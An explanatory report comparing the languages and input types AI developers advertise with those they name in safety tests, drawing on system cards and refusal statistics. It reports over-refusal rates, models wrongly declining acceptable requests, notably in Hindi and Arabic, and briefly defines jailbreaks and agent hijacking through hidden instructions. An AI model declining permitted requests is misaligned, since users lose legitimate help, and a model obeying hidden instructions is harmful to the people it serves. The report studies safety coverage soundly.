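# Which Languages and Input Types Frontier AI Developers Report Testing for Safety

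## What safety documents report and how coverage is compared

A system card, which some developers call a model card or technical report, is a report that an AI developer publishes when it releases a model or product. It describes what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, the results, and the safeguards the developer added. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, and often of images and sound, and then answer requests in ordinary language. People type to them, talk to them and send them photos of documents, in dozens of languages. Developers test for safety in some of those languages and with some of those types of input, and outsiders consult the system card to find out which.

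Developers write their own system cards, mostly about tests they ran themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which appeared on July 24, runs to 194 pages. Anthropic did most of the testing in-house, with contributions from outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The company publishes a card with every model release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models. Each card therefore describes a model as it was tested around its release. Anthropic notes that the scores it gives for older models differ from those in the older models' own cards because it keeps revising the tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a different kind of card, a machine-readable file that tracks a system's hazards and their fixes from version to version.

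Developers do not have to follow a common template for their safety documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of recent documentation from five developers, found that xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Google's for Gemini 3 also covered training data, architecture and sustainability. OpenAI had the most extensive safety sections, for GPT-5, and Anthropic had the most detailed reporting on whole systems, for Claude 4.5. A topic may appear in one card and not in another only because the two are laid out differently.

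A product page has a different purpose from a safety document. The developer uses it, or the technical documentation or licence, to tell customers what the product accepts and produces, and has a commercial reason to make the list long. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a website that summarises the company's system cards in tables, falls between the two types of document. Its tables for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have a row for the types of input the model takes but none for languages.

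### Kinds of test and kinds of input

The simplest safety test is the refusal test, in which the tester sends the model harmful requests, one at a time, and counts how often it avoids helping. Anthropic reports the result as a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests for which the answer did not facilitate the harm. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure, so testers also send acceptable requests on sensitive subjects and measure the over-refusal rate, the share that the model wrongly declines.

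Long-conversation tests, which developers call multi-turn tests, check whether a model that behaves appropriately at first stops doing so later in the conversation. At Anthropic, policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and another Claude model uses them to play the user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. In red teaming, which is more open-ended, people or programs look for any way to make the system misbehave. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Agent tests, for models that act by running code or using websites, check whether the model carries out harmful tasks and whether an attacker can hijack it with instructions hidden in an email or a web page.

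The system tested also varies within one card. Anthropic reports separate refusal results for the model alone, as other companies access it through the API, and for the claude.ai website, where Anthropic's standing instructions guide the model. Neither set of results covers the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

Modality means a type of input or output: text, image, speech, other audio or video. An input can involve both a modality and a language, as a photo of a letter written in Hindi does. Developers do not always classify modalities as a user would expect. In the *Transparency Hub*, for example, Anthropic counts voice dictation as text input.

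### Three lists of languages

Three different lists of languages can apply to one model, and they are easy to confuse when reading quickly. The card for Claude Opus 5 includes some information on each.

| List | What it records | Claude Opus 5, according to its system card |
|---|---|---|
| Supported languages | Languages the developer says the product handles | "Multilingual", with no list |
| Benchmarked languages | Languages in which the developer measured ability | 42, 11 and 44 languages, on three benchmarks |
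| Safety-tested languages | Languages in which the developer ran a safety test | Seven, for single harmful or acceptable requests |

The benchmarks are exams. Global MMLU translates a standard set of questions into 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU covers ten languages of India plus English, and INCLUDE draws its questions from regional academic and professional examinations in 44 languages. The refusal test covers seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The refusal test languages appear on page 52 of the card, and the exams appear on page 186.

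A good score on a Yoruba capability test is evidence that a model understands Yoruba, but not that it refuses harmful requests in Yoruba. If anything, a good score makes the lack of a safety test in Yoruba matter more, because a model that writes the language well can also write usable harmful instructions in it. The statement that a model was "evaluated in 44 languages" can therefore be true even if none of those evaluations tested safety.

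### Named, unnamed and unreported coverage

For each safety test, coverage is named if the document lists the languages or inputs tested. It is unnamed if the document uses only a general term such as "multilingual", and unreported if the document gives no information about the languages or inputs.

The Opus 5 card reports test languages at three levels of detail. Anthropic names the seven languages used in the general refusal test. The captions to the single-request results on child safety and on suicide and self-harm refer only to "all tested languages", so readers have to assume these are the same seven listed a few pages earlier. The card names no languages for the long-conversation tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) also distinguishes between levels of detail when it audits model releases, scoring separately whether they report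 any multilingual benchmark and whether they list its languages.

If a safety document doesn't mention a test, the developer may still have run it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published results from a new set of long conversations about elections and said it had already run the set internally across the past couple of model launches. The earlier cards did not mention the test.

A safety document may also leave out the language of a test because the writer thought it obvious that the test was in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed safety papers published by computational linguists from 2020 to 2024. Of the papers that studied only English, 50.6% never mentioned English, while every paper on another language, or on several, named what it studied. To classify the papers that named no language, the reviewers had to check their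 datasets. Outsiders can seldom do the same for a system card, because many developers keep their test sets private.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* infers that developers who report no multilingual safety test either tested only in English or reported no safety testing at all. A developer may also have tested in other languages without publishing it, so the coverage it names is best read as the minimum it tested. But customers and regulators can rely only on that minimum, since nobody outside the company can check a test that the company never described.

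Developers could easily remove the ambiguity by declaring gaps in their testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" for models that anyone can download and modify. It includes boxes that a developer ticks to declare that it did not systematically test safety across languages, or did not comprehensively test it across modalities. Such declarations are unflattering, which may be why developers need a form that prompts them to disclose these gaps.

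### Where the duty to name languages comes from

The expectation that researchers say which language they tested predates today's large language models. It comes from natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language, and is named after the linguist Emily Bender. She recounts its history in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*. In 2009 she argued that a system is not "language independent" just because nobody built knowledge of a particular language into it. Researchers who tune and test a method only on English cannot know whether it works for other languages. English puts spaces between words, changes word forms relatively little and keeps a fairly fixed word order, and many languages do none of these things.

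In 2011 Bender advised researchers to state the language they study, even if it is English, because leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". The advice caught on only in 2019, when several colleagues independently began to call it the Bender rule. It is now usually worded as "always name the language you're working on". Ducel and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, annotated nearly 1,000 conference articles by hand and trained classifiers to label the rest. They found that 80 to 90% of articles at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, followed the rule, compared with 60 to 70% at ACL, the field's main conference.

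Bender called naming the language the bare minimum. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) went much further, asking for a written description to accompany every dataset used to train or test a system. Their template includes a standard language tag (en-US for American English), a prose description of the language variety, the modality (spoken, signed or written), and details about the speakers and the people who labelled the data. They wanted this for test data as much as for training data, because the test data limit what anyone can claim about performance. They also observed that stating that a detail is unavailable is more informative than leaving it out. Tech Policy Lab (2021) issued a revised template after a 2020 workshop.

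*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, from which the system card descends. Every released model would have a record of one or two pages, with separate results for each group of people or set of conditions that matters to its intended use. Developers would list the "relevant factors", which could foreseeably change how well the model performs, and the "evaluation factors", for which they report results, and explain any difference between the two. Under this scheme, a developer that sells a speech product in Hindi and tests safety in English text would have to explain why.

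The proposal did not explicitly include language among the factors. One of its two sample cards describes a toxic-comment classifier trained on comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but the card's text does not name a language. Yong and colleagues later explicitly extended Bender's rule to safety research, arguing that training a model to behave safely in one language does not reliably make it safe in another.

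### Measuring coverage

To compare what developers advertise with what they test, it helps to count pairs. A pair is one language in one type of input, such as Korean text or Korean speech. It counts as supported if the developer says the product handles it, and as covered if a safety document names a safety test in that language and that input. Then:

coverage = supported pairs with a named safety test ÷ all supported pairs

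A hypothetical product that handles 50 languages in both text and speech has 100 pairs of language and input type. If its developer reports safety tests in seven languages for text and one for speech, eight of the 100 pairs have a reported test, so coverage is 8%.

In that figure, a language with two million speakers counts as much as one with a billion. The alternative is to weight each pair by the number of people who speak the language. Suppose the 50 languages in the invented example have 6 billion speakers in total, the seven tested in text have 3.6 billion, and the one tested in speech has 1.2 billion. Each language counts once for text and once for speech, so the total is 12 billion, the covered part is 4.8 billion, and weighted coverage is 40%.

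Both figures are correct, but they give developers different incentives. Testing the other 43 languages in text would add 43 points to the plain figure but only 20 to the weighted one, so a developer judged by the weighted figure has little reason to go beyond the largest languages. The weights also depend on whether second-language speakers are counted. The Ethnologue estimates that Bender quotes in The Gradient give English 379 million first-language speakers and Mandarin 918 million. With second-language speakers included, English leads with 1,132 million to Mandarin's 1,117 million. Speaker counts also differ from user counts, which only the developer can measure.

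Both versions of the ratio count a test of ten Korean prompts the same as a test of ten thousand, and a test the model failed the same as one it passed. If all seven of the invented product's text tests used single requests, its coverage for long conversations would be zero, which is a good reason to compute the ratio separately for each kind of test.

The kind of harm tested is also left out. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, by an amount that depended on the harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards, and strongest against intellectual property violations. The findings are only indicative, but they are enough to show that a language tested only for copyright should not be counted as tested for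 safety in general.

The denominator needs as much care as the numerator because the developer sets it, and can raise its coverage ratio by advertising support for fewer languages or input types. If the invented product handled speech in only 20 of its 50 languages, there would be 70 supported pairs, and coverage would rise to about 11% without any extra tests. Where a developer advertises only "multilingual" support, as Anthropic does in the Opus 5 card, readers can't calculate the ratio from the card alone and have to get the list of supported languages from the product documentation.

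## The languages and input channels that developers advertise

Anthropic gives different counts of the languages Claude supports in different places. In November 2026 the Claude app had menus in ten languages. In *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, Anthropic published exam scores for 15 languages and claimed that Claude works in "most world languages". These statements can all be true because a translated menu, a published score and an ability to write a language are different things. OpenAI and Google make similarly mixed claims. Anyone calculating the coverage ratio has to work out what the developer means by "supported" before choosing the denominator.

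### Translated menus

An app's supported languages are often just the ones its menus and buttons appear in. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists 11 display options in ten languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish, which has separate versions for Latin America and Spain. Anthropic adds that "you can still chat with Claude in any language", whatever the setting. A Polish speaker would have to choose menus in another language but could still write to Claude in Polish.

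OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 languages, from Albanian to Vietnamese, under the question "What languages do you support?" The list leaves out English, but a screenshot in the article shows the app set to English, so the total is 60. These are the languages available for the app's display, which ChatGPT normally sets to match the user's browser or phone. The list does not cover every language ChatGPT can write. It omits Hebrew and Yoruba, for example, although ChatGPT can answer in Hebrew.

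OpenAI offers its models through one interface in 60 languages, but the menus on its platform for software developers are in English only. OpenAI tells customers that they can send prompts there in any language.

The list of languages in which an app's menus are available is some evidence of which users the company expects, but poor evidence of what the model can do. A company that translates its app into Amharic or Somali is inviting speakers of those languages to use it, so the list is a reasonable minimum set of languages for safety testing, even though people will also use the product in many others.

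### Reading and writing a language

Google makes the most specific claim about the models themselves. In its cloud documentation as of November 2026, it lists 109 languages that all Gemini models "can understand" and says that any Gemini model capable of text responses can also respond in them. The list includes Krio (Sierra Leone), Dhivehi (the Maldives) and Meiteilon (Manipur, India), as well as Latin and Esperanto. Google gives a short code for each language but doesn't indicate how well the models handle each one.

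A list like this is easy to check against a safety document. If Google reports a safety test in Hindi, that covers one language out of 109. But the list applies to every Gemini model, from the frontier Gemini 4 Argon to the small, cheap Flash-Lite versions, and the page doesn't show which languages the models handle well and which they barely manage.

OpenAI gives no number or list of supported languages for its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. As of July 2026, it told customers that the models can handle "a wide range of languages" but are "optimized for English". It also said that a prompt in Spanish is "likely" to get a reply in Spanish, and advised customers to keep each prompt in one language for the best results. OpenAI is more candid here about the advantage English has than Google is in its list, but nobody can calculate a coverage ratio without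 a number of supported languages.

Google claims "over 140 languages" for Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, which are smaller than Gemini and free to download, but it doesn't list them. That is at least 30 more than it names for Gemini. A reader can't tell which languages account for the difference, or whether Google applied the same standard to both families. For Gemma 4, the newest version, the page describes the types of input but gives no language count.

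### Features with shorter lists

A feature built on a model may not support every language the model does. Google's embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, support 101 languages but omit eight that Gemini supports: Assamese, Bosnian, Croatian, Dhivehi, Krio, Meiteilon, Odia and Uyghur. This affects a common kind of product, a chatbot that searches a company's documents and then answers from what it finds. If a business builds one in Croatian using only Google's models, Google claims to support the language for answering but not for searching.

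The differences are larger in Gmail. Google lists eight languages in which Gemini can draft an email and 29 for the Gemini side panel. Arabic is only on the longer list. Hindi is on neither, although it is one of the 109 languages that Gemini models understand. For personal accounts, Google offers drafting only in the United States.

Anthropic has a separate language setting for voice mode, which lets people talk to Claude and hear it reply. Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (July 23, 2026) lists the same 11 language options that the company offers for menus, but it introduces them with "include", so the list may be incomplete. Anthropic's help article *Use voice mode* refers only to "many more languages" and describes every language except English as in beta, meaning that Anthropic still regards voice mode in those languages as unfinished.

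Claude also handles the same language differently in text and in speech. When someone types in Korean, Claude recognises the language and replies in it. Voice mode supports Korean too, but it does not detect the speaker's language, so a Korean speaker has to choose Korean in the settings or ask Claude aloud to switch. This difference is one reason to count Korean text and Korean speech as separate pairs.

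A licence can also give the word "supported" a legal meaning. Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, come with a list of supported languages and licence terms that govern how the models are used.

The table gives the main counts, with English included.

| Developer and product | What the developer supports | Languages | Named? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude app | Menus | 10 | Yes | November 2026 |
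| Anthropic, voice mode | Spoken conversation | 10 | Yes, perhaps not all | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude models | Published exam scores | 15 | Yes | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude models | Reading and writing | "Most world languages" | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Menus | 60 | Yes, except English | June 2026 |
| OpenAI, developer platform | Menus | 1 | Yes | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, API | Reading and writing | "A wide range" | No | July 2026 |
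| Google, Gemini models | Understanding, and responding where the model produces text | 109 | Yes | November 2026 |
| Google, embedding models | Search by meaning | 101 | Yes | November 2026 |
| Google, Gemma 3 and 3n | "Multilingual support" | Over 140 | No | November 2026 |
| Google, Gmail side panel | Use of the Gemini panel | 29 | Yes | Undated |
| Google, Gmail drafting | Writing an email | 8 | Yes | Undated |

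### Anthropic's scores by language

Anthropic's multilingual page is unusual in giving a quality score for each language. The scores come from Global MMLU, the translated exam that also appears in the Claude Opus 5 system card, and cover four models: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The 15 languages are English, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, French, Indonesian, German, Arabic, Simplified Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba.

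Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English, so English is always 100%. For five of the other languages, this is how many points each model fell short of its English score:

| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Swahili | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
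| Yoruba | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

The gap between English and other languages varies widely by model. In Yoruba, it is 1.5 points for Fable 5.2 and 13 points for Haiku 5.5, so a claim that "Claude" supports Yoruba covers models that differ considerably in how well they support it. The model a customer gets can depend on what they pay. On Anthropic's free plan, for example, voice mode uses Haiku.

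Haiku's score of 87.0% in Yoruba is a percentage of its own English score, not the share of questions it answered correctly. If a model answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87.0% would mean it answered 78.3% correctly in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. Anthropic does not give the English scores on the page, so readers can't do this calculation for the real models. They also can't tell from the table whether Opus or Sonnet answers more questions correctly in French, because each model is compared only with itself.

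The test conditions also favour the models. Anthropic ran them at the maximum effort setting, at which a model does the most reasoning before it answers, and customers who want quicker or cheaper replies will use lower settings. Anthropic also left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety classifiers blocked. These made up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, but that is larger than many of the differences in the table. For Opus 5.5, the 11 languages from Spanish to Hindi all score between 99.1% and 99.3%, so their order means little. The drop in Yoruba is too big for the exclusions to explain. Because the exam is multiple-choice, a model can do well at it without being able to write well in the language.

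Anthropic does not explain why it chose these 15 languages out of the 42 in the exam. Igbo and Chichewa are missing, although Global MMLU covers both. Russian is also missing, although it is one of the seven languages in Anthropic's refusal test for Opus 5. Anthropic says in general terms that Claude "is capable in many languages beyond those benchmarked" in the table and keeps "meaningful capabilities" even in languages with fewer digital resources.

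Anthropic makes the broadest claim, that Claude takes input and produces output in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number so that computers can store and display it, covers practically every script in everyday use, so the condition excludes very little. Linguists count about 7,000 living languages, so "most" would literally mean more than 3,500, including many that people seldom write down. Anthropic probably didn't mean the word so exactly, but anyone calculating coverage for Claude has to choose between 15 languages and a figure in the thousands. That choice will affect the result far more than another round of tests would.

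A listed language is not supported equally in every form. Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script rather than transliterated into another alphabet. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters on their phones, and the scores for those languages may not apply to what they type. Anthropic also recommends that customers name the language they want in their standing instructions to the model, because this is more reliable than leaving Claude to infer it from the conversation.

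Anthropic tells customers to test Claude in any languages relevant to their own use. This is sensible advice for checking quality. A shop in Nairobi knows better than Anthropic what a good answer to its customers looks like in Swahili, and it can check a sample in an afternoon. Safety is harder for the shop to check. It would need a large set of harmful requests in Swahili, covering subjects from self-harm to weapons, and people able to judge the answers. Few customers have either, so if the developer has not tested a language for safety, customers are unlikely to test it thoroughly themselves.

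In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released two months before Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes language support in even more general terms. It says that the model is multilingual, that the quality of its output varies by language, and that it produces only text. The multilingual page shows roughly how much quality varies, at least for the newer models and for 14 languages besides English. Neither source gives a complete list of languages.

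### Types of input

Developers describe inputs more precisely than languages, probably because software fails immediately if a customer sends a file type the model can't accept. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini models* listed text, images, video, audio and PDF documents as inputs for Gemini 3 Pro, and text as its output. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13, 2026, also handles video, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Inputs can differ between versions of one model. All versions of Gemma 4 accept text and images, but only E2B and E4B also accept audio.

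Some models can also operate a computer by receiving pictures of the screen and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists this feature, Computer Use, as a preview in a model that Google has since retired in favour of newer Flash versions. In September 2026 Google made its Computer Use sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model can work on a screen, generally available to cloud customers. Screens make languages hard to count because they can show text in any language, written by people with no connection to the user.

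Claude accepts text, images and documents, and it can hold spoken conversations on phones, desktop computers and the web. The Opus 5 card describes the model's output as text only, so another part of the product must produce the voice. Voice mode offers Haiku, Sonnet and Opus but not Fable, the model with the smallest language gaps in Anthropic's table. Switching from typing to talking may therefore also change which model answers.

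Developers seldom say which languages each type of input supports. Google states that Gemini models understand 109 languages but does not specify whether it means typed text, recorded speech or the writing in a photo. A safety test in typed Hindi would cover one of 109 pairs of language and input if the claim applies only to typed text, or one of 545 if it applies to all five inputs of a model such as Gemini 3 Pro.

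Brief product announcements often leave out languages. Google's cloud service also sells other developers' models, and its release notes for September and October 2026 include several. The entry for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 covers coding, the use of software tools and the length of text the model can process. The entry for xAI's Grok 4.7 records only that a preview is available. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Google specifies text and image input. None of these three entries mentions a language, and neither does the entry for Google's own Gemini 4 Argon. Most customers would not look for this information in release notes, and the developers may make language claims elsewhere.

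### How the claims have grown since 2023

Google's lists have grown the most. In 2023, before Gemini, Google offered software developers a model family called PaLM. In May 2024, Google's *Available languages* still carried a warning that the PaLM API supported only English and that other languages "may produce unexpected results". The same page also had a list for Gemini, with 20 languages from Italian to the end of the alphabet. The November 2026 list has 65 in the same range. The additions include Marathi, Persian, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, each with tens of millions of speakers. The two lists come from different Google sites, so differences between products may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it. The Gemma family also expanded, from English only in its first two generations to more than 140 languages in the third.

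Speech support came later and also began with English. TechFinitive's *Google introduces more languages to Gemini Live* reported in October 2024 that Google was extending Gemini Live, its voice assistant, from English to more than 40 languages. At first, each device could use at most two languages. Around that time, Google advertised the Gemini web app in "more than 40 languages", while the phone app had its own list of languages and countries.

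Anthropic followed on a smaller scale. *Speak With Claude AI App in Real-Time Interactions* (Johnivan, 2025) described Claude's new voice mode in May 2025, when it worked only in English and only on phones. Fourteen months later, Anthropic offered it in ten languages and on computers too. Counted as pairs of language and input channel, Claude's speech support grew from one to at least ten.

Anthropic's general claims about text have not grown in the same way. In February 2025, an earlier version of its multilingual page, *Multilingual Support*, described Claude as "highly performant in languages not benchmarked below". By November 2026, Anthropic described Claude only as "capable in many languages", although its models were stronger by then. In a July 2025 help article, Anthropic was more modest than in either version, writing that Claude had the most training in English, performed well in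 a range of other common languages and had "some ability to communicate in less common languages". For several months in 2025, a customer asking about a less common language could have read that Claude was "highly performant" or that it had "some ability", depending on which page they found first.

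## Text refusal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's main safety test for text uses seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The Claude app offers menus in ten languages. English, French, Hindi and Korean are the only four of those in the test, which leaves out Spanish, German and Japanese, among others. Anthropic used the seven languages to test Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and named the same ones in at least three other system cards that year. It does not explain why it chose them where it describes the test.

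### Running and scoring the test

Anthropic bases the test on its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The test covers 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. Each area has harmful prompts and acceptable ones on the same subjects. For example, asking how to make a drug at home would be harmful, but asking how long the drug stays in the body could be acceptable. Anthropic's policy experts revise the prompts as threats and real-world use change.

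Each prompt is a single message in one of the seven languages, and Claude answers it once. On the API, Anthropic runs the prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. For claude.ai, it adds a near-final version of the website's system prompt. Both tests run without Anthropic's production safeguards, which might have stopped a harmful answer from reaching a real user.

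Claude can also "think", or write out its reasoning before it answers. The API results for Opus 5 combine runs with thinking on and off. On claude.ai, thinking is always on for this model, so the two setups differ in their use of thinking as well as in the system prompt.

Another Claude model then grades the answers. For Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the Opus line, Anthropic replaced the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4 tended to give scores at the two ends of the scale, while Opus 4.6 gives more scores in the middle, so it catches moderate violations that Sonnet 4 may have passed as harmless. Changing the grader can therefore lower a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same.

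Claude can pass a refusal test either by refusing or by steering the user towards something safe. An answer that begins with a refusal can still fail. In one scenario from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details of how to inject more safely. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" because it wants to see a wide range of possible failures. Many of the answers it flagged actively discouraged drug use.

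Opus 5 gave harmful answers less often on claude.ai than on the API, but declined acceptable requests slightly more often. Its harmless response rate was 98.54% on claude.ai and 96.34% on the API, which means that about 15 in every 1,000 harmful requests got a harmful answer on claude.ai, and about 37 on the API. Its over-refusal rate was 0.47% on claude.ai and 0.09% on the API, or roughly five and one wrongly declined requests per 1,000 acceptable ones.

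The system prompt's effect is easier to isolate in Fable 5.1, because this model always thinks, both on the API and on claude.ai. Its harmless response rate was 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. Harmful responses fell from about 53 per 1,000 to about five with Anthropic's system prompt. The API rate applies to companies that build on the API without writing their own safety instructions, before any production safeguards.

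Anthropic does not give the number of prompts alongside these results, but the margins of error allow an estimate. If they are ordinary 95% intervals and the answers are independent, the margin of 0.16 points on Opus 5's API score implies about 53,000 graded answers. The margin on its claude.ai score implies about 28,000, roughly half as many, which is consistent with that setup having one thinking setting and the API having two. An even split of the 53,000 answers across seven languages would give about 7,600 per language, easily enough to support a separate score for each.

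The API score for Fable 5.1 has a larger margin, 0.73 points, which by the same calculation implies only about 3,600 answers, or about 520 per language. Anthropic may have used a smaller sample or calculated the margin differently.

### Which results Anthropic pools

All of these scores are pooled, and the Opus 5 card gives no figure for any single language. Anthropic published both pooled and separate scores for three models in April 2026, and in each case the pooled score equals the plain average of the seven languages. Each language, including English, Hindi and Korean, therefore counted for one seventh of the result, regardless of how many people use Claude in it. The later tables probably weight languages the same way.

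Anthropic also pools the single-request results across languages for child safety and for suicide and self-harm. On child safety, Opus 5 had a harmless response rate of 100% in both setups, which means it also scored 100% in each language, unless failures were rare enough to disappear in rounding. On suicide and self-harm, it scored 99.28% on the API and 100% on claude.ai. The API figure doesn't show whether the failures were spread across languages or came mostly from one.

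### Scores by language in April 2026

The separate scores are in an appendix to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026. Anthropic had made this model available only to a limited set of partners for defensive work in cybersecurity, but it ran its standard tests anyway. It also included two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the harmless response rates, where higher is better:

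| Language | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.64% | 98.00% | 98.37% |
| Arabic | 97.90% | 98.93% | 99.71% |
| Chinese | 97.53% | 98.36% | 99.36% |
| French | 97.78% | 98.29% | 99.16% |
| Korean | 98.01% | 98.78% | 99.51% |
| Russian | 97.97% | 98.04% | 99.20% |
| Hindi | 98.06% | 99.32% | 99.59% |
| All seven | 97.84% | 98.53% | 99.27% |

Anthropic found "minimal observed differences" between languages for Mythos Preview. The lowest score, in Chinese, and the highest, in Hindi, are about half a point apart. Its table of these scores omits margins of error, but the margin on the pooled score is 0.12 points. If each of the seven languages had an equal share of the answers, the margin for a single language would be about 0.3 points. With seven languages, a gap this size between the highest and lowest scores could easily be chance.

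The description fits only Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to about 16 in 1,000 requests in English and three in 1,000 in Arabic, a difference far too large to be due to chance. English had the lowest score of any language for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. By contrast, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reported that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

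The over-refusal rates, where lower is better, help to explain the pattern:

| Language | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Arabic | 0.05% | 0.49% | 1.09% |
| Chinese | 0.08% | 0.37% | 0.57% |
| French | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.61% |
| Korean | 0.08% | 0.43% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 0.05% | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| Hindi | 0.06% | 0.83% | 1.11% |
| All seven | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.71% |

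Opus 4.6 declined acceptable requests nearly three times as often in Hindi and Arabic as in English. It also gave the fewest harmful answers in those two languages, so it seems to have been more cautious in them overall. Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern in Hindi.

Greater caution may not explain the whole difference, because the grader could also be worse at recognising harmful detail in Hindi than in English. That would raise the Hindi score even if the responses were no safer. The over-refusal figures suggest that at least part of the difference is real, since overlooking harm would not obviously lead the grader to count more refusals of acceptable questions. Having speakers of each language check the grader would settle this, but Anthropic reports no such check alongside these tables.

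Results differed much more between subjects than between languages. On illegal and controlled substances, a policy area Anthropic had just added, Mythos Preview failed to answer appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's overall score was 1.4 points lower, and this area accounts for almost all of the difference. Anthropic published one breakdown by language and discussed the weakest subject separately, so readers can't tell whether the drug answers were equally poor in, for example, Korean and French.

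The seven languages were probably not new in April. Anthropic lists three changes to its single-request tests since the cards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: the new area for drugs, a separate set of prompts for disordered eating, and a merger of two sets on child abuse. All three concern subjects, and Anthropic would likely have listed a change in languages too.

### A harder test in English only

The same appendix has results from a harder version of the test, which Anthropic labelled experimental and ran "in English only".

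The harder prompts were synthetic variations on the standard ones. Anthropic used 1,000 per category for Mythos Preview, down from 5,000 for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The harmless response rates were 99.14% for Mythos Preview, 99.27% for Sonnet 4.6 and 99.19% for Opus 4.6. All three are better than the same models' English scores on the standard test, which is surprising for a harder test. For Mythos Preview, much of the difference is because the harder set has no drug prompts. Opus 4.6 also over-refused less on the harder prompts (0.04%) than on the standard English ones (0.39%).

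Anthropic dropped the harder test with Opus 4.8. Recent models had scored at or near the maximum, and the test added little information beyond the standard prompts. That is a reasonable ground for retiring the test in English. But high English scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform in Arabic or Hindi, and Anthropic did not report trying the harder prompts in those languages before dropping them.

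### The end of the breakdown

By Opus 4.8, Anthropic had also stopped publishing separate scores for each language, though it still named the seven languages and published the pooled results. The table shows what four cards from 2026 contain, with each model's scores taken from its own card.

| Model and date of card | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Scores by language |
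|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 7 | 97.84% | Not available there | 0.06% | Not available there | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, between April and July | 97.98% | 99.17% | 0.36% | 0.49% | No |
| Opus 5, July 24 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% | No |

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says it now groups its safety results by subject and reports the API and claude.ai separately because people use Claude through both. It also explains the new grader and the end of the harder test, but it does not mention that the language tables are gone. The caption under the over-refusal scores still says that bold type marks the best result "for each language", although the table lists no languages.

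Anthropic may have judged that the breakdown by language was no longer worth the space because the languages differed so little for Mythos Preview, but one good result is weak evidence for that. Two of the three models in the April tables showed clear differences, and every later model went through new training that could have changed the pattern. The column for claude.ai came after Mythos Preview, so none of these four cards shows whether the website's system prompt helps as much in Hindi as in English. This would be well worth knowing for Fable 5.1, where the prompt removed about nine in ten harmful answers.

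Restoring the tables would take Anthropic little work, because it already grades each answer and has to know the language of every prompt to run the test in seven languages.

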